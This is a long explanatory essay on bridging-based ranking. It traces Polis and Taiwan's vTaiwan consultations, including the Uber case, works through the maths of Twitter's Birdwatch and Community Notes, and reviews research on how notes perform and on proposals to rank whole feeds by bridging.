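# Polis, vTaiwan and bridging-based ranking: from Taiwanese consultations to Community Notes, social media feeds and AI training

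## Polis and the vTaiwan consultations, 2012 to 2018

Bridging-based ranking orders statements, posts or comments so that those at the top have the approval of people who usually disagree with each other. Counting votes is more familiar and easy to understand, but it does badly where opinion is divided because the top places go to whatever the largest group likes. A statement that a minority rejects almost unanimously can beat one that most people on every side would accept.

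Engagement-based ranking, common on social media, orders items by the predicted chance that a user will click, react, share or stay. Provocative content does well because angry replies count as engagement just as grateful ones do. In *Sorting a Public*, Moats and Tseng review research that connects engagement metrics with divisive and misleading content. They cite a study of Reddit, where far-right groups used upvotes and downvotes to promote what they liked and bury what they disliked, without having to argue with anyone.

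Bridging means building understanding, trust or agreement across a social divide. A bridging-based ranking needs an estimate of who usually disagrees with whom, and a score that rises only when people on more than one side approve. The technologist Aviv Ovadya popularised the term in 2022, when the open-source program Polis had already been in use in Taiwan for seven years. That same year, Twitter's Birdwatch (now Community Notes on X) brought a different bridging algorithm to a mass audience.

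### Polis and vTaiwan

Colin Megill and a few friends in Seattle began developing Polis in 2012. *"Coherent Mode" for the World's Public Square*, by Megill, Barry and Small (2022), traces the idea to the protests in Iran in 2009 and 2010 and to Occupy Wall Street in 2011. They argue that Twitter had been good at getting people into the street but much less good at helping a crowd arrive at anything as definite as a law. In Polis, participants answer an open question with short statements and vote agree, disagree or pass on other people's statements, one at a time.

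Its largest early test came out of another protest. In 2014 students and activists occupied Taiwan's parliament for more than three weeks over a trade agreement with China. Members of g0v (pronounced "gov zero"), a community of volunteer programmers, supported the occupation and emerged with more public credibility than the government. Barry (2016), in *vTaiwan*, reports that a minister, Jaclyn Tsai, asked at a g0v hackathon that December for a platform where the whole country could deliberate about policy, and that volunteers built vTaiwan within weeks. They included the programmer Audrey Tang, who became digital minister in 2016.

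The first version of vTaiwan ran on ordinary forum software. Three volunteers moderated it full-time, and each topic drew tens of people. Chia-Liang Kao, a g0v co-founder, had tried Polis on a dispute among conference organisers and found that it broke the deadlock. vTaiwan switched to Polis, and by Barry's account participation grew a hundredfold.

### How the algorithm works

*Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure. It starts with a table that has a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Agreement is recorded as +1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. Most people never see most statements, so the software fills each gap in the table with the average vote on that statement. It drops anyone who has voted on fewer than seven statements. The procedure does not use the statements' wording, which is why the software worked in Traditional Chinese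 without adaptation.

A table with a hundred columns puts each participant at a point in a hundred-dimensional space. Polis reduces this to two dimensions with principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the directions along which the votes differ most. On the resulting map, people who vote alike sit close together. Because Polis fills in missing votes with averages, someone who has cast few votes looks average and lands near the centre. Polis corrects for this by multiplying each person's distance from the centre by the square root of C/Cₚ, where C is the number of statements and Cₚ is the number that person has voted on. A participant who has voted on 25 statements out of 100 therefore moves to twice the original distance. Small and colleagues admit that the correction is somewhat ad hoc.

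K-means clustering then divides the map into opinion groups. The method needs the number of groups in advance, so Polis tries every number from two to five and keeps the one with the best silhouette coefficient, a measure of how much closer people are to their own group than to the others. The groups are based only on votes, not on declared party or occupation. Because the minimum is two, Polis reports a division even when opinions form a single cluster.

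The last step is the one that bridges. For each statement and each group, Polis estimates the probability that a member agrees, and it multiplies these estimates together:

score = product over all groups of (agree votes + 1) / (all votes + 2)

The added 1 and 2 stop a few early votes from producing a probability of zero or one. With no votes, a group's estimate is one half. Passes count among "all votes", so they also lower the score. Small and colleagues called this "group-aware consensus" in 2021, but it is now usually called group-informed consensus.

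Suppose that a conversation has settled into a group of 80 people and a group of 20, and that everyone votes on two statements.

| Statement | Agree, group of 80 | Agree, group of 20 | Agree overall | Group-informed consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 72 | 2 | 74% | 73/82 × 3/22 ≈ 0.12 |
| Y | 52 | 14 | 66% | 53/82 × 15/22 ≈ 0.44 |

A majority count ranks X first, but Polis ranks Y first by a wide margin. The Polis score is roughly the chance that people drawn at random, one from each group, would all agree with a statement, so the group of 20 counts as much as the group of 80. Even if all 80 members of the large group had backed X, its score would have reached only about 0.13.

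This protection depends on how the clustering divides participants. If it treats the same hundred people as one group, the formula gives X 0.74 and Y 0.66, which again follows the majority count. A minority that the map does not separate from its neighbours gets no special weight. The score also does not measure importance, so a platitude can score very high. Small and colleagues wanted to let participants mark a statement as important to them, partly because Polis is poor at setting priorities among ideas that people already accept.

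Later versions of Polis also choose which statement a person sees next. They favour statements that are new, that few people skip, that help to place people on the map, or that have high agreement. Agreement is measured as the share of all participants who agree, without multiplying the shares from each group. This routing did not yet exist in 2015.

### The Uber consultation

Uber entered Taiwan in 2013 and soon came into conflict with the taxi trade and the transport ministry. Tang has said that vTaiwan's existing process did not work for this dispute, because its legitimacy depended on all the domestic stakeholders taking part. In the summer of 2015 the organisers used Polis to ask whether UberX, in which drivers carry passengers in private cars, needed to obey the same laws as taxis and rental firms. The instructions on vTaiwan's *UberX 自用車載客* were to begin with "I feel", put one feeling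 in each statement and not reply to others. According to a note there, the purpose was to find the different groups and the opinions they shared, not to count heads.

Voting opened officially on 15 July and lasted a month. Moats and Tseng, who obtained the daily data, count 1,737 participants, 196 statements and 47,539 votes, or about 27 votes per person. Small and colleagues put participation at close to 2,000. After moderation and the seven-vote rule, 1,238 people and 98 statements remained in their analysis.

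The map had four groups on the first day, three on the second and two from the third day to the end. Tang has described the original four as the camps for Uber, for taxis, for rural places and for transport law, but Moats and Tseng could not tell from the first day's votes what distinguished them. Tang's 2016 post on the consultation, which survives in translated excerpts collected by Nishio, interprets the shift from four groups to two as people coming together. Early instability in the grouping is at least as likely an explanation. There were only a few dozen statements to vote on during the first two days, and Small and colleagues warn that the best number of groups tends to fluctuate early in a conversation.

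The two lasting groups were for and against Uber. This division formed the horizontal axis of the map and accounted for 22% of the variation in the votes. The vertical axis, which seemed to track attitudes to regulation, accounted for only 6.2%, mostly because people on both sides wanted some regulation. Both groups also wanted liability insurance and put safety first. The anti-Uber group rejected the statement that taxi drivers had bad manners but accepted that taxi service could improve. The best-known statement, written by a participant, urged the government to use Uber's challenge to raise the quality of taxis until drivers and passengers enjoyed the same standard. It had 95% support across all groups.

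MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018) reports that seven statements finished with almost universal approval. Its explanation, which Tang shares, is that each side began drafting statements to win votes from the other and refined them over time. The daily data only partly fit this explanation. One of the seven would let drivers join several fleets and platforms, but a moderator had entered a very similar statement on 30 June, two weeks before voting opened. The same moderator had entered one on insurance for Uber drivers. As an example of the anti-Uber side toning itself down, Tang's post gives a statement that the ministry should act against unlicensed vehicles. This statement also closely resembles one of the moderator's opening entries, and it is older than the harsher demand it supposedly softened. In these cases, which statements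 rose probably changed more than what people wrote.

Tang has said that ideas with more than 85% approval across the groups became the agenda for ministers, but the instructions that participants saw in 2015 don't include this threshold. It is also unclear whether the product formula was used to choose the winning ideas. Small and colleagues list the Uber results by overall agreement among participants, and at 95% overall agreement the choice of formula hardly matters because no sizeable group can be opposed.

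### Software, moderators and ministries

The algorithm drew the map and showed people which statements had support on both sides. Separately, the interface had no reply button. Tang told MIT Technology Review that people who cannot reply to each other have much less reason to troll. Any forum could copy this feature without the mathematics. Some conversation still took place, as Moats and Tseng found waves of statements that plainly answered earlier ones.

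The facilitators recruited participants through taxi and Uber drivers' groups and bought Facebook advertisements to reach both sexes and all regions. They wrote the opening statements and removed or reworded about half of those submitted, which they judged unclear, irrelevant or repetitive. They also chose a yes-or-no question, although Small and colleagues advise against narrow binary questions because these flatten the conversation. Moats and Tseng suspect that the wording made two camps likely from the start.

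Their more serious charge is that the display may have hardened the camps. In their own maps the voters form a spectrum, and many people in each group supported statements from the other side. The software split voters into two groups slightly before the statements turned into simple praise of Uber or complaints about it. They do not claim that the split caused this change, and their maps use only the agree votes, which could hide some real hostility. Still, the worry is reasonable for any bridging system, because it has to identify sides before it can reward agreement between them. Nobody ran the same consultation without the map, and Small and colleagues acknowledge that no study had tested how the display affects behaviour.

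Tang describes a guarantee that ministry officials would meet taxi fleets, Uber and the associations for two hours to work through the agenda from Polis. That commitment may have mattered as much as the software. vTaiwan's first case, a law on closely held companies, went from consultation to statute in three months in 2015, using the old forum and with about 20 people in the room.

### What entered the rules

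Barry lists the points the government pledged to ratify. Taxis would no longer have to be yellow. App-based taxis could operate if they did not undercut metered fares. Apps would have to show the car, the driver, an estimated fare and customer ratings, and operators would report each ride for tax. Moats and Tseng confirm that the transport ministry revised several clauses of the relevant regulations and acts. Tang also lists surge pricing and a provision that lets rural co-operatives dispatch cars in the same way.

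Uber itself resisted regulation. In November 2016 it was still appealing to the new president, Tsai Ing-wen, according to Toh's *Uber Says Taiwan Should Let the People Decide Whether It Can Stay* (2016). In *Press a button and get the facts* (2017), Uber dismissed as "absurd" the demand that it register as a taxi company, and on 10 February 2017 it suspended its service (FPRI, *Uber's Taiwan Trauma*, 2017). It came back, worked with rental firms and taxis, and by May 2019 was fighting a new draft regulation (Uber, *Push a button and get the facts*, 2019). By Tang's account, Uber now operates as a registered taxi fleet. Tang's claim in Kamiya and Tang (2026) that Taiwan resolved the issue "within a few short months" is therefore true of the public's view of fair rules, but resolving the issue with Uber took years longer.

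Tang's 2016 post was titled "Uber responds to vTaiwan's coherent blended volition". The last three words come from early writing on how to make artificial intelligence safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky had proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", the idea that a powerful AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, and act on that. In the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's variation, coherent blended volition, people work this out themselves by talking until they reach something that each side recognises as containing enough of its own view. Tang stresses that blending is not averaging. In the 2026 interview, Tang called the ride-sharing case a "first implementation" of the idea, which makes it an early link between Polis and AI alignment. Megill's team had designed the software earlier, with protest movements in mind, so the link lies in how Tang understood the consultation.

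### Why the results did not bind the government

Jaclyn Tsai had offered g0v a binding consultation, but in practice the government promised only to act on the points of consensus or explain, point by point, why it could not yet do so. No statute required even this, so the promise depended on the government that had made it. In March 2016 about 450 people used vTaiwan to settle a years-long dispute over online alcohol sales. They agreed that buyers should pay by credit card only and collect their orders at convenience stores, where staff could check their age, and by late April a draft bill was in parliament. Tsai Ing-wen's administration then took office and withdrew all pending bills, including this one.

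By August 2018 vTaiwan's website claimed 26 cases, 80% of which had led to "decisive government action". Jason Hsu, a legislator who had helped to set vTaiwan up, called it "a tiger without teeth" in MIT Technology Review, and Kao warned of "openwashing" if ministers went on ignoring results. The new government used vTaiwan only for digital matters and kept it away from the contested pension and labour reforms. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Trailblazers of digital participation* notes that the government can refuse to discuss an issue there, and that the process favours educated people who are comfortable with technology.

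Join, a petition platform that civil servants run, also used Polis. It had nearly five million users by 2018, compared with the 200,000 people who had ever taken part in vTaiwan. One petition on Join was for caning as a punishment for drunk driving, sexual assault and child abuse. More than 10,000 people voted, and they split into three groups: those for caning, those against it, and those who thought it too mild. The statements that all three groups supported were about prevention, such as fitting cars with alcohol locks. Agencies that take part in Join must respond point by point to any petition with more than 5,000 signatures, but they can reject it.

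## Twitter's Birdwatch and what it owes to Polis, 2019 to 2022

Twitter came to bridging while trying to deal with misleading posts. In 2019 it relied on its staff and professional fact-checkers to judge them. Baxter, Coleman and colleagues (2024) recall in *The Making of Community Notes* that checks often took days and that small teams could not keep up with the volume. Many users also did not want a technology or media company to decide what was true. Late in 2019 Keith Coleman, who had run Twitter's consumer products, began to prototype alternatives.

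The team settled on letting ordinary users write short notes to appear under posts. Wikipedia had shown that a crowd could work quickly and on a huge scale, although the team thought Wikipedia had some problems with trust and bias. In early 2020 the team showed mock-ups to people from across the American political spectrum, including notes on posts about Covid, Nancy Pelosi and Donald Trump. People liked notes that dealt with the details of a post and gave sources, even on posts by people they liked.

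The Birdwatch pilot opened on 25 January 2021 with 500 contributors, and for a long time it had between 1,000 and 10,000. Their notes appeared only on a separate site. The team was so unsure what people would write that it considered putting an animation of a burning dumpster at the top of the page. Notes initially showed their contributors' names, but many people were uncomfortable correcting a president under their own name, so Twitter made the notes anonymous.

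### From the 84% rule to matrix factorization

In the first version, a note passed if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful". This threshold was high, but it did not depend on who the raters were, so a few dozen like-minded people could get any note passed. Researchers outside Twitter pointed out in 2021 that coordinated groups could abuse the rule. Twitter also published the ratings and the code, so an attacker could work out exactly how many votes a note needed.

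The team spent a lot of time on variants of PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages by the links they receive from other highly ranked pages. By December 2021 it was comparing several families of algorithm on notes from the pilot. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) lists a weighted average of ratings, a score based on the reputations of authors and raters, a cross-partisan score, a score based on the reasons that raters ticked, and several versions of matrix factorization. Matrix factorization models ratings using a few numbers inferred for each rater and each item, and one version of it performed best in the comparison.

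Baxter, the engineer who led the work on the algorithm, gives another reason why it learns who disagrees with whom from the ratings of notes alone. The team ruled out the more obvious evidence, what people like, post and share, because outsiders could not have checked the results without access to private data.

It does this by predicting every rating, where 1 means "helpful" and 0 means "not helpful":

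predicted rating = global mean + rater leniency + note intercept + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

The global mean reflects how often people rate notes helpful in general, and leniency reflects how generous a particular rater is. Each rater and each note also has a viewpoint factor, a positive or negative number. The prediction includes the product of the two factors, so it goes up when their signs match and down when they differ. The algorithm receives no information about who is a Democrat or a Republican. It estimates all these numbers by adjusting them until the predictions fit the ratings people gave. The note intercept is the helpfulness that leniency and viewpoints can't explain, and Twitter uses it alone to decide whether to show the note.

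A single number is a crude measure of a person's viewpoint. Wojcik and colleagues tried adding a second, but it reduced the prediction error on ratings held back for testing only from 0.076 to 0.073. The data were also sparse, with a median of four ratings per note before filtering.

### Why approval from one side is not enough

Several combinations of numbers can fit the same ratings. If everyone who rated a note liked it and they all share a viewpoint, the note could have a high intercept, or it could simply appeal to people like them. The algorithm chooses between these combinations by penalising large values. It minimises the squared prediction errors plus 0.15 times the square of each intercept (including the global mean and leniency) and 0.03 times the square of each viewpoint factor. The penalty for an intercept is therefore five times the penalty for a viewpoint factor of the same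 size.

The effect appears in a simplified case where the global mean is fixed at 0.5, every rater's leniency is fixed at 0, each rater's viewpoint is either +1 or −1, and the penalties apply once per rating. A "helpful" rating is then 0.5 above the starting prediction, and only the note's intercept *i* and viewpoint *v* can make up the difference.

If equal numbers of raters on both sides find the note helpful, giving the note a viewpoint would improve the prediction for one side and worsen it for the other, so *v* is 0. The best intercept minimises (0.5 − *i*)² + 0.15*i*², which gives *i* = 0.5/1.15, or about 0.43.

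If only raters at +1 have rated the note, and all found it helpful, the note's intercept *i* and viewpoint *v* are the values that minimise (0.5 − *i* − *v*)² + 0.15*i*² + 0.03*v*². At the minimum, 0.15*i* equals 0.03*v*, so the viewpoint is five times the intercept. The intercept is therefore 0.5/6.15, or about 0.08, and the viewpoint is about 0.41.

| Ratings | Note intercept | Note viewpoint | Outcome at a threshold of 0.40 |
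|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides "helpful" | 0.43 | 0 | Shown |
| Only +1 raters, all "helpful" | 0.08 | 0.41 | Not shown |
| +1 raters "helpful", as many −1 raters "not helpful" | 0 | 0.49 | Not shown |

The second note has 100% approval and would have passed the old rule. In this simplified case its intercept stays at 0.08 whether ten or ten thousand people at +1 rate it, so a crowd of like-minded people gains little by adding more ratings. The intercept is this low because intercepts carry the heavier penalty. It would be 0.23 with a penalty of 0.15 on both numbers, and 0.41 with the two penalties swapped, which would be enough for Twitter to show the note.

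The two sides do not need equal numbers of raters. If everyone approves and one rater in five comes from the other side, the intercept is just over 0.40. If only one in ten does, the intercept is 0.36 and the note fails. The formula does not measure accuracy directly. Baxter argues that people who are inclined to reject a note will check it closely, so their approval is good evidence that it is right.

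### Thresholds and filters

In 2022, a note with an intercept of at least 0.40 became "currently rated helpful" and appeared under the post. A note at −0.08 or below became "currently rated not helpful", and notes in between needed more ratings.

Twitter ran the algorithm twice. The first run left out notes with fewer than five ratings and raters with fewer than ten, and gave the remaining notes provisional labels. Twitter then dropped raters if fewer than 66% of their early ratings matched those labels. A rating counted as early if it was among a note's first five and came within 48 hours, before the rater could copy the result. Raters who had also written notes needed at least five provisionally helpful notes for every unhelpful one, and an average note intercept of at least 0.05. These filters removed about half of the raters and half of the ratings, and the second run produced the final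 labels.

The filters keep out careless and malicious raters, but they also stop counting the ratings of anyone who regularly rejects notes that both sides like. Such a person may be careless, or may belong to a minority that a single axis describes badly.

The public code has since become much more complicated. By August 2023 it ran to 6,282 lines of Python, according to Vitalik Buterin (2023, reposted by Binance). It still centred on the viewpoints of raters and notes, but it also ran several other models, which sometimes raised notes that had scored between 0.3 and 0.4. Baxter described further defences at the TED conference in 2026 (transcript in Coleman, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). X may treat raters with nearly identical histories as one person, and it compares volunteers' ratings with those of randomly chosen raters.

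### The experiments of 2021 and 2022

Twitter tested the algorithm by surveying users who were not Birdwatch contributors. Each respondent saw a post that a contributor had annotated. One group saw the post without the note, another saw it with the note, and both groups said whether they agreed with the post's main claim. A third group saw the post with the note and rated how helpful the note was.

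The December 2021 survey, called Wave 2 (N=7,387), used 38 notes and helped Twitter choose the algorithm. People who saw notes selected by matrix factorization were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading claim than people who saw no note. For notes that passed the 84% rule, the figure was 22%. More people also found the matrix factorization notes helpful, by about three percentage points among Democrats and ten among Republicans. But the estimate for Republicans had a margin of error of about 12 points, so that improvement is uncertain.

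In April 2022, Wave 3 (N=15,935) tested the winning algorithm on 46 new notes, and the reduction in agreement was 26%. Some shrinkage is normal when researchers pick a winner and measure its lead on the same data. The new set also included notes that scored between 0.3 and 0.4, too low to appear on Twitter, which may have weakened the effect. Wave 3 did not include the 84% rule for comparison, so the evidence that bridging informs people better than a supermajority rule comes only from Wave 2. Opinion of the notes still differed by party, with 78% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans finding them at least somewhat helpful.

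Seeing a note did not measurably change whether people called the post as a whole accurate. Wojcik and colleagues suspect that some readers accept the correction but still feel that the post expresses a larger truth. The surveys also cannot measure how often the algorithm promotes false notes because, for ethical reasons, the researchers read the notes beforehand and removed those with factual errors on matters of broad public interest, three in each wave.

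The platform test was larger and more realistic. Between 27 July and 27 September 2022, 20% of American users could see the notes that had passed the threshold as they used Twitter normally. About 2.4 million of them saw at least one. They were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the annotated posts than users who could not see the notes. This is good evidence that notes change what people share, but not that bridging in particular does, because Twitter did not test notes chosen in some other way.

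In early October Twitter made the notes visible to everyone in the United States. A month later, Poynter (2022) reported that Elon Musk, the company's new owner, planned to rename the system Community Notes.

### Evidence on descent from Polis

Birdwatch and Polis share an aim, but that does not prove that Birdwatch was based on Polis. Twitter's team could have reached the idea independently, or known about Polis without using its method.

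The most direct claim that Birdwatch descends from Polis comes from the Polis side. In November 2022, Megill and colleagues wrote that Birdwatch "builds on Polis' algorithms, methods and concepts". They were proposing that Twitter turn Birdwatch into a general system for public deliberation, and a close relation to Polis helped their case. In the same paper, they called Birdwatch's ranking algorithm "novel" and did not identify any part of it that came from Polis.

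Baxter's account deserves more weight than anything the Polis team or Tang has said, because Baxter had no obvious reason to exaggerate a debt to someone else's software. WIRED's *Elon Musk Embraces Twitter's Radical Fact-Checking Experiment*, published in late 2022, reports that Baxter had described Polis, along with other research, as a "major inspiration". Megill told the magazine that Twitter had got in touch that year and that Baxter had travelled to Seattle for a long lunch. "They knew about our work," Megill said, and they seemed keen to see what they could build on.

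The lunch took place in 2022, but Twitter was already testing matrix factorization and a cross-partisan score in December 2021, so it cannot have got either idea from that meeting. Polis had been in public use for years by then, and the team may well have known of it before the pilot, but Coleman and Baxter do not seem to have said when they first came across it.

In an October 2022 paper, Wojcik and colleagues, including Coleman and Baxter, cite Polis as one of a few earlier applications of bridging. Another is a leaderboard of Twitter users whose posts both Democrats and Republicans liked, from work by the sociologist Chris Bail, who also advised the project. They say their own method differs from these because it places people along a continuous line without needing to divide them into groups. They also say that the term "bridging-based ranking" was coined while they were developing and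 releasing their algorithm. Ovadya's report appeared in May 2022, so the term came after the design was well under way.

Polis and Birdwatch both reduce a large, mostly empty table of votes to a few numbers per person. Polis fills the gaps with averages and calculates its score by multiplying rates of agreement across groups. Birdwatch fits only the ratings that people gave and uses each note's intercept as its score. For the factorization, Wojcik and colleagues cite work on recommender systems, including a 2006 post by Simon Funk about predicting film ratings for Netflix. Baxter had worked on recommender systems at Twitter before Birdwatch. These systems normally use factorization to show each person what that person will like, but the Birdwatch team used it to give each note one score for everybody.

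The two methods can still rank the same statement first. In the earlier Polis example, statement X had more votes but statement Y had support in both groups. If the larger group is placed at +1 and the smaller at −1, and every vote except "agree" counts as "not helpful", the simplified Birdwatch formula gives X an intercept of about 0.01 and Y about 0.14. Y wins under both systems, but Twitter would show neither, because Birdwatch publishes only notes that score high enough, whereas Polis is used to find the best common ground available.

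The team does not mention Polis in its later accounts. Its 2024 history of the project discusses Wikipedia and PageRank. Rachitsky's *An inside look at X's Community Notes*, a 2025 podcast with Coleman and Baxter, includes Buterin's essay and a paper on rewarding honest answers in its references, but nothing on Polis. At TED in 2026, Tang, the host, asked what had led to the invention. Coleman answered that it went back to following the 2016 presidential election on Twitter and wondering how anyone could tell what was true. Tang did not mention Polis either. This suggests that the team does not think of Birdwatch as an adaptation of Polis, though omissions in interviews for a general audience are weak evidence, especially since the 2022 paper cites Polis openly.

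Tang has linked Community Notes to Polis many times, in increasingly strong terms. Several of the remarks are undated, but their numbering in an online archive gives a rough order. In one that seems to come from before February 2025, Tang called Community Notes "partly inspired by the Polis algorithm". On 22 July 2025, in *Interview with Nikkei Asia* (2025), Tang said that its design was "heavily inspired by Polis in Taiwan" and "basically, it's a joint effort". In remarks that appear to be later, Tang called it "directly inspired by our work 10 years ago with Polis", said that it uses "the same bridging system design that we published", and described "the POLIS protocol" as the default on X and other platforms. In three more remarks with no clear date, Tang called the Polis algorithm a "precursor", said that Twitter "adopted this idea" after Taiwan did, and said that the algorithm "inspired"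 Community Notes.

"Partly inspired" fits the evidence well, since Baxter has acknowledged the influence and the 2022 paper cites Polis as a precedent. "The same design" correctly describes the aim but not the algorithm, and there is no sign that Twitter derived its formula or code from Polis. "Joint effort" may reflect more recent contact, because Tang also describes working with X on Collaborative Notes, a later feature in which AI helps draft notes.

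## Bridging as a principle for social media feeds, 2022 to 2026

Birdwatch ranked notes but did not change the order of posts. While it was still a pilot, Ovadya (2022) argued in *Bridging-Based Ranking* that platforms should order whole feeds by the same principle. His argument is mainly about the people who make content. Attention brings money, status and power, so platforms set the rewards for politicians, journalists and entertainers when they direct attention. In 2012, for example, YouTube changed its main measure of success from views to watch time, which encouraged people to make longer videos. If outrage attracts attention, engagement-based ranking gives people a reason to produce more of it.

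Many critics of engagement-based ranking want chronological feeds instead. Ovadya objects that these reward whoever posts most, and that they can't replace recommendations that don't rely on a list of followed accounts, such as YouTube's suggestions for the next video. WhatsApp shows messages chronologically, yet it has had many of the same problems in Kenya, India and Brazil. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama and colleagues propose "middleware", in which outside companies supply ranking algorithms and each user picks one. Ovadya would enjoy having that choice but thinks it does little to change the incentives, because a politician still gains by attacking the other side if millions of people pick feeds that flatter their own.

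He defines bridging-based ranking as ranking that "rewards behavior that bridges divides", for example by promoting content that leads to positive interactions across diverse audiences. Of two articles on immigration, the one that helps opponents understand each other would rank above the one that leaves them ranting. Bridging differs from showing people more posts from the other side, which can increase polarisation.

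Ovadya knew of no perfect example of bridging-based ranking in public use. The closest systems didn't rank a whole feed. They were Birdwatch, Polis, Facebook's apparent experiments with promoting comments that a diverse audience liked, and Remesh, software that the United Nations used to look for shared views in war-torn Libya.

Ovadya does not fully trust companies or politicians to decide what a platform should reward, because companies profit from attention and politicians can use ranking to stay in power. He proposes citizens' assemblies, in which a representative sample of the affected public hears from experts and interested parties and then decides. South Korea has used this kind of process for nuclear policy and France for climate change. He accepts that an assembly might reject bridging, but he wants platforms to adopt it as the default in the meantime, since nobody voted for engagement-based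 ranking either.

### A general theory of bridging

Ovadya and Luke Thorburn, a researcher at King's College London, turned the proposal into a general theory in 2023. They describe feeds, "collective response systems" such as Polis, and facilitated deliberation as ways of allocating scarce attention. A feed has a limited number of places, so showing one post means leaving out another. A facilitator chooses who speaks next at a meeting. Polis picks which statement someone votes on next, and displays the statements with the most support across groups. Ovadya and Thorburn call any of these systems bridging to the extent that it increases understanding and trust across divides. An algorithm that promotes posts with support from different groups may not meet this definition, because it may have no such effect.

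A bridging system needs a model of the divide, which can be a network of who interacts with whom or a map of opinion like those that Polis and Community Notes infer from votes and ratings. It also needs a signal that a particular post will help, such as approval from people who usually disagree. Other signals can come from surveys that ask people how warmly they feel towards each party after seeing certain posts, or from software that detects contempt in a post's wording. Someone also has to measure whether relations between the groups improve over time, because a signal can rise while relations stay the same.

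Ovadya and Thorburn discuss several ways bridging-based ranking could go wrong. Puppy videos would score well because they please everyone, but they would do nothing for politics. People on the left and right may share a prejudice against a minority, and a post that appeals to it would also score well. They also cite a study in which one intervention made partisans less hostile to each other but more supportive of partisan violence.

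### The record of Community Notes

Community Notes is the largest deployment of bridging, and because X publishes the data, outside researchers can check how it performs. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) reports that users wrote 1.6 million notes in the four years to January 2025. Only 8.3% ever reached "helpful" status and appeared under a post. A post can have several proposed notes, and 13.55% of posts with at least one ended up with a helpful note.

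A low share can be reasonable, since many proposed notes are wrong, badly written or unnecessary. But raters had not rejected most of these notes. In the four-year data, 87.7% were still waiting for more ratings. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reports that some notes disappear after being displayed, especially those on health and politics, and puts the share displayed at around 10% and falling. The number of notes displayed on X may still be growing. Coleman said at TED in 2026 that it had doubled in four months.

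Notes also appear slowly compared with how fast the posts they correct spread. In *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024) found a median of 18.1 hours between a post and its note. Posts that received notes typically got half of the reposts from their first 36 hours within about six hours. In early 2025, the median delay was still over 15 hours from the post but under five from the writing of the note, according to Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*. This suggests that much of the delay comes before anyone has written a successful note, rather than from waiting for opponents to agree on it. Delays can be longer in emergencies. During Hurricanes Helene and Milton, only 10% of a sample of popular false claims got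 a visible note, after 46 hours on average, according to ISD's *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025).

Once a note appears on a post, people share it much less. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, tracked 40,078 posts in the spring of 2023, of which 6,757 received notes. They compared each noted post with a weighted average of posts that had spread in the same way up to that point but never got a note. On average, notes cut later reposts by 46.1%. Chuai and colleagues, using a different method and a longer period, estimated a 62.0% reduction. Slaughter and colleagues estimate that reposts over a post's whole life fall by only 11.6%, because so much sharing happens before the note appears.

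People whose posts receive a note are also more likely to delete them, but they do not seem to post misleading content less often afterward. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compares posts that received notes with similar posts whose proposed notes never appeared. Mohammadi and colleagues cite research in which replies became 13.2% angrier after a note appeared.

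Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite independent research that found high agreement between displayed notes and professional fact-checkers. It is less clear how much of this agreement is due to bridging. In *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) asked ten people to judge 160 notes, half from before the bridging algorithm replaced the 84% rule in February 2022 and half from after. The later notes had a higher mean score (28.8 against 15.5), but a difference this large could easily be due to chance in such a small sample (p = 0.155).

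Bertani and colleagues also found that contributors' viewpoint factors were less sharply divided into two camps after the change, although the share of negative interactions between contributors rose from 32% to 39%. The same pattern held among people who were active in both periods. However, the study had no control group, and Twitter was changing in other ways at the time.

### When opponents cannot agree on a note

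A system that requires agreement before showing a note will often show none where people disagree most. In August 2023 Donald Trump posted his police mugshot with the caption "Election Interference". Contributors wrote 90 notes on it, more than on any other post in the four years of data, and none reached helpful status. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found the same tendency around four elections.

| Election | Share of election notes displayed | Share of all notes displayed in the same period |
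|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

By comparison, 39% of notes about scams and impersonation appeared. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti think the algorithm was holding back the notes it was designed to hold back, because its single viewpoint factor matched the main political divide in all 13 countries they examined. Worse notes about elections may explain some of the gap. But Mohammadi and colleagues cite a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which found that 74% of accurate notes about the 2024 American election never appeared.

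In the 2024 interview, Baxter replied that a note without agreement across the divide may not be able to change people's minds. Coleman added that showing notes that seem biased could reduce trust in the whole system. Baxter also pointed out that people who disagree about almost everything can still accept that a video of a bombing is two years old.

This defence is reasonable if a note is meant to persuade the side it contradicts. It is less convincing when applied to undecided readers, who miss an accurate note because more committed people could not agree on it. Coleman's worry about trust is plausible, but he did not cite a test in which people saw contested notes.

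### Adoption on other platforms

The model has spread despite these problems. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (Arora, Aouidef and Goel, 2026) lists Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube as having adopted or piloted it. YouTube announced its pilot in 2024, and Meta and TikTok followed in 2025. Meta began with the algorithm X had published, and TikTok kept its professional fact-checkers alongside the notes.

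Arora and colleagues have also built a prototype called Crossnote, which attaches notes from X to matching posts on Bluesky. Of 340 claims that had received helpful notes on X, they found 140 on Bluesky. In a test on the live stream of posts, about 73% of the software's matches were correct. Even when a match is correct, the note reflects agreement only among raters on X, and Bluesky's users may be divided along different lines.

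### Experiments with whole feeds

Studies of Community Notes do not show what would happen if a platform ranked its whole feed for bridging. In earlier experiments with Meta, researchers switched Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds or showed them less from like-minded sources, and neither change had a detectable effect on polarisation. These results support Ovadya's doubts about chronological feeds. They also suggest that engagement-based ranking may contribute less to polarisation than he feared, at least over the length of an experiment.

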